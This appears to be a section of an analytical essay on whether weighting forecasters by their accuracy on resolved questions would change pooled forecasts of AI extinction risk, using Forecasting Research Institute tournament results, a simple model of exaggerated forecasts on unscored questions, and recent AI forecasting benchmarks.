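### Why the weights hardly change a catastrophe forecast

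The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

A short formula shows what this means for a pooled forecast:

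weighted mean − simple mean = *ρ* × *v* × *s*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between people's weights and their forecasts, *v* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and *s* is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If accuracy is unrelated to people's extinction forecasts, *ρ* is zero and weighting does not change the mean.

In the pool with ten alarmists at a third of the normal weight, *v* is 0.21 and *s* is 28 percentage points. Weighting lowers the mean from 16.2% to 10.3% only because nearly everyone with a low weight also gives a very high forecast (*ρ* = −0.98). With the same spread of weights and a correlation of −0.1, the mean would fall only to 15.6%. The tournament had 169 participants at the start, too few to rule out a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction, but even that would move this mean by less than one point.

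Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on the AI questions alone would only slightly change a pooled forecast of extinction from AI. If each of the four AI results counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the groups' average probabilities give squared errors of about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. Weighting by the inverse of the error would give each expert about 1.4 times a superforecaster's weight. In a pool with equal numbers of both, where everyone gives their group's 2022 median for extinction from AI (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts), this would raise the mean from 1.7% to 1.9%. That is an increase of about a tenth, although the two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

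Accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks is a poor guide to who is right about extinction risk. Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a good reason to move their timelines earlier. But they disagree with the experts about extinction mostly because they disagree about what AGI would do once it arrived.

Weighting people for being superforecasters is different from weighting them by their scores in this tournament. Giving all the weight to superforecasters would cut the published estimate of extinction risk from AI to about an eighth of the experts' figure, though the two groups' scores don't justify preferring either. Track records also can't determine how much weight to give the many AI researchers who have never made a scored forecast. Giving them no weight limits the result to the opinions of people who chose to make scored forecasts, while giving them an average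 weight isn't based on their track records.

### Accurate on scored questions, expressive on the rest

A forecaster with an excellent record can still give expressive answers to questions that nobody will score. In the simple model of misreporting, Ruth adds *b*/(2*k*) to her belief, where *b* is her gain from a higher number and *k* is the weight she puts on accuracy. Suppose *b* is 0.02 on every AI question. On questions that will resolve next year, she cares a lot about her score, so *k* is 10 and she adds a tenth of a percentage point. On extinction by 2100, her *k* is only 0.1, so she adds ten percentage points. If she believes the risk is 10%, she says 20%, and nobody can tell from her record.

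Track-record weighting would then give Ruth more influence over the question on which she exaggerates, because she answered the short-range ones honestly. A group that wanted to move a weighted estimate of extinction risk could first spend several years forecasting elections and oil prices carefully. Few campaigners would be that patient, but congenial inference produces the same result without a plan. A person can reason carefully about questions that will be resolved and rely on her side's arguments for the rest, as some proponents of AI risk may have done in the 2022 tournament.

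Track records can reveal expressive answers only if they include questions the camps care about, such as the results of AI safety tests or the damage from AI-related incidents. A campaigner has no reason to shade a forecast of hydrogen prices, so a good score on it doesn't show whether she would shade one about AI.

A scoring rule can reward exaggeration for a while if events happen to go the exaggerator's way. Suppose that in 2022 someone privately gave a 10% chance to an AI result that later occurred, but said 40% to make AI seem more urgent. Her squared error would be 0.36, compared with 0.81 for her honest forecast. Such luck averages out over many independent questions, but AI results tend to surprise people in the same direction at the same time. A record built from a few years of AI questions therefore partly measures which way someone's forecasts leaned.

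### Newer results on AI questions

Forecasters have repeatedly made large errors on AI benchmarks, though the size and direction of the errors have varied. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt, who had commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, recalls that the first year's results fell far into the upper tails of the predicted distributions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. If that pattern held, weighting by recent accuracy would favour the researchers more than weighting by older accuracy would.

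On at least one later question, some forecasters overestimated progress instead of underestimating it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real software faults. The best score was 72% when forecasters made their predictions, and some expected it to approach 90% by the end of 2025 because scores usually rise quickly in that range. It finished at around 80%. A forecaster who had added a margin for fast progress because of the earlier results would have overshot.

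AI systems have also become competent forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI models and human superforecasters on the same kinds of question. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a more cautious review of Metaculus's own tests, finds that AI systems have nearly reached the accuracy of the platform's community median but remain behind the professional forecasters whom Metaculus selects.

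Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes forecasts from FRI's expert panel of when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how their record looks. The early results suggest that superforecasters, who this time expected faster progress than the experts did, were the closest of the three groups, though matching a score isn't the same as beating it and the question may still resolve later.

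AI forecasters would solve one problem with track-record weighting, because a model can answer thousands of questions, enough to reveal even a ten-point bias that a human forecaster could hide for years. But those questions also resolve within months, so an excellent record would be as weak a guide to a model's forecast of extinction by 2100 as it is to a person's.

### What the 2030 questions could add

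The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that the organizers promised prizes for accuracy on these questions, so participants had a financial reason to be honest, although a distant one. The questions cover American spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, global temperature, public-health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

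One forecasting question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09 (99% divided by 91%). The outcome also depends on Bostrom's judgment, so it measures AI progress only to the extent that his judgment is accurate.

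FRI also plans a wider comparison, which may be more useful. It will check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, and whether those who did best over eight hold different views about extinction. A clear relationship would be the first good reason to let track records change a catastrophe forecast. Without one, weighting by track record would have nothing to correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending track-record methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

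The questions that resolve in 2030 could also provide some evidence about expressive forecasting. If the strongest proponents of AI risk did as well as others on the questions that resolved by 2025 but consistently overestimated what AI would do by 2030, that would be equally consistent with shading their more distant forecasts and with an honest mistake about the speed of AI. Hardly anyone in the tournament gave more than a tiny chance to extinction by 2030, so the questions that resolve then will not directly test anyone's estimate of extinction risk by 2100.
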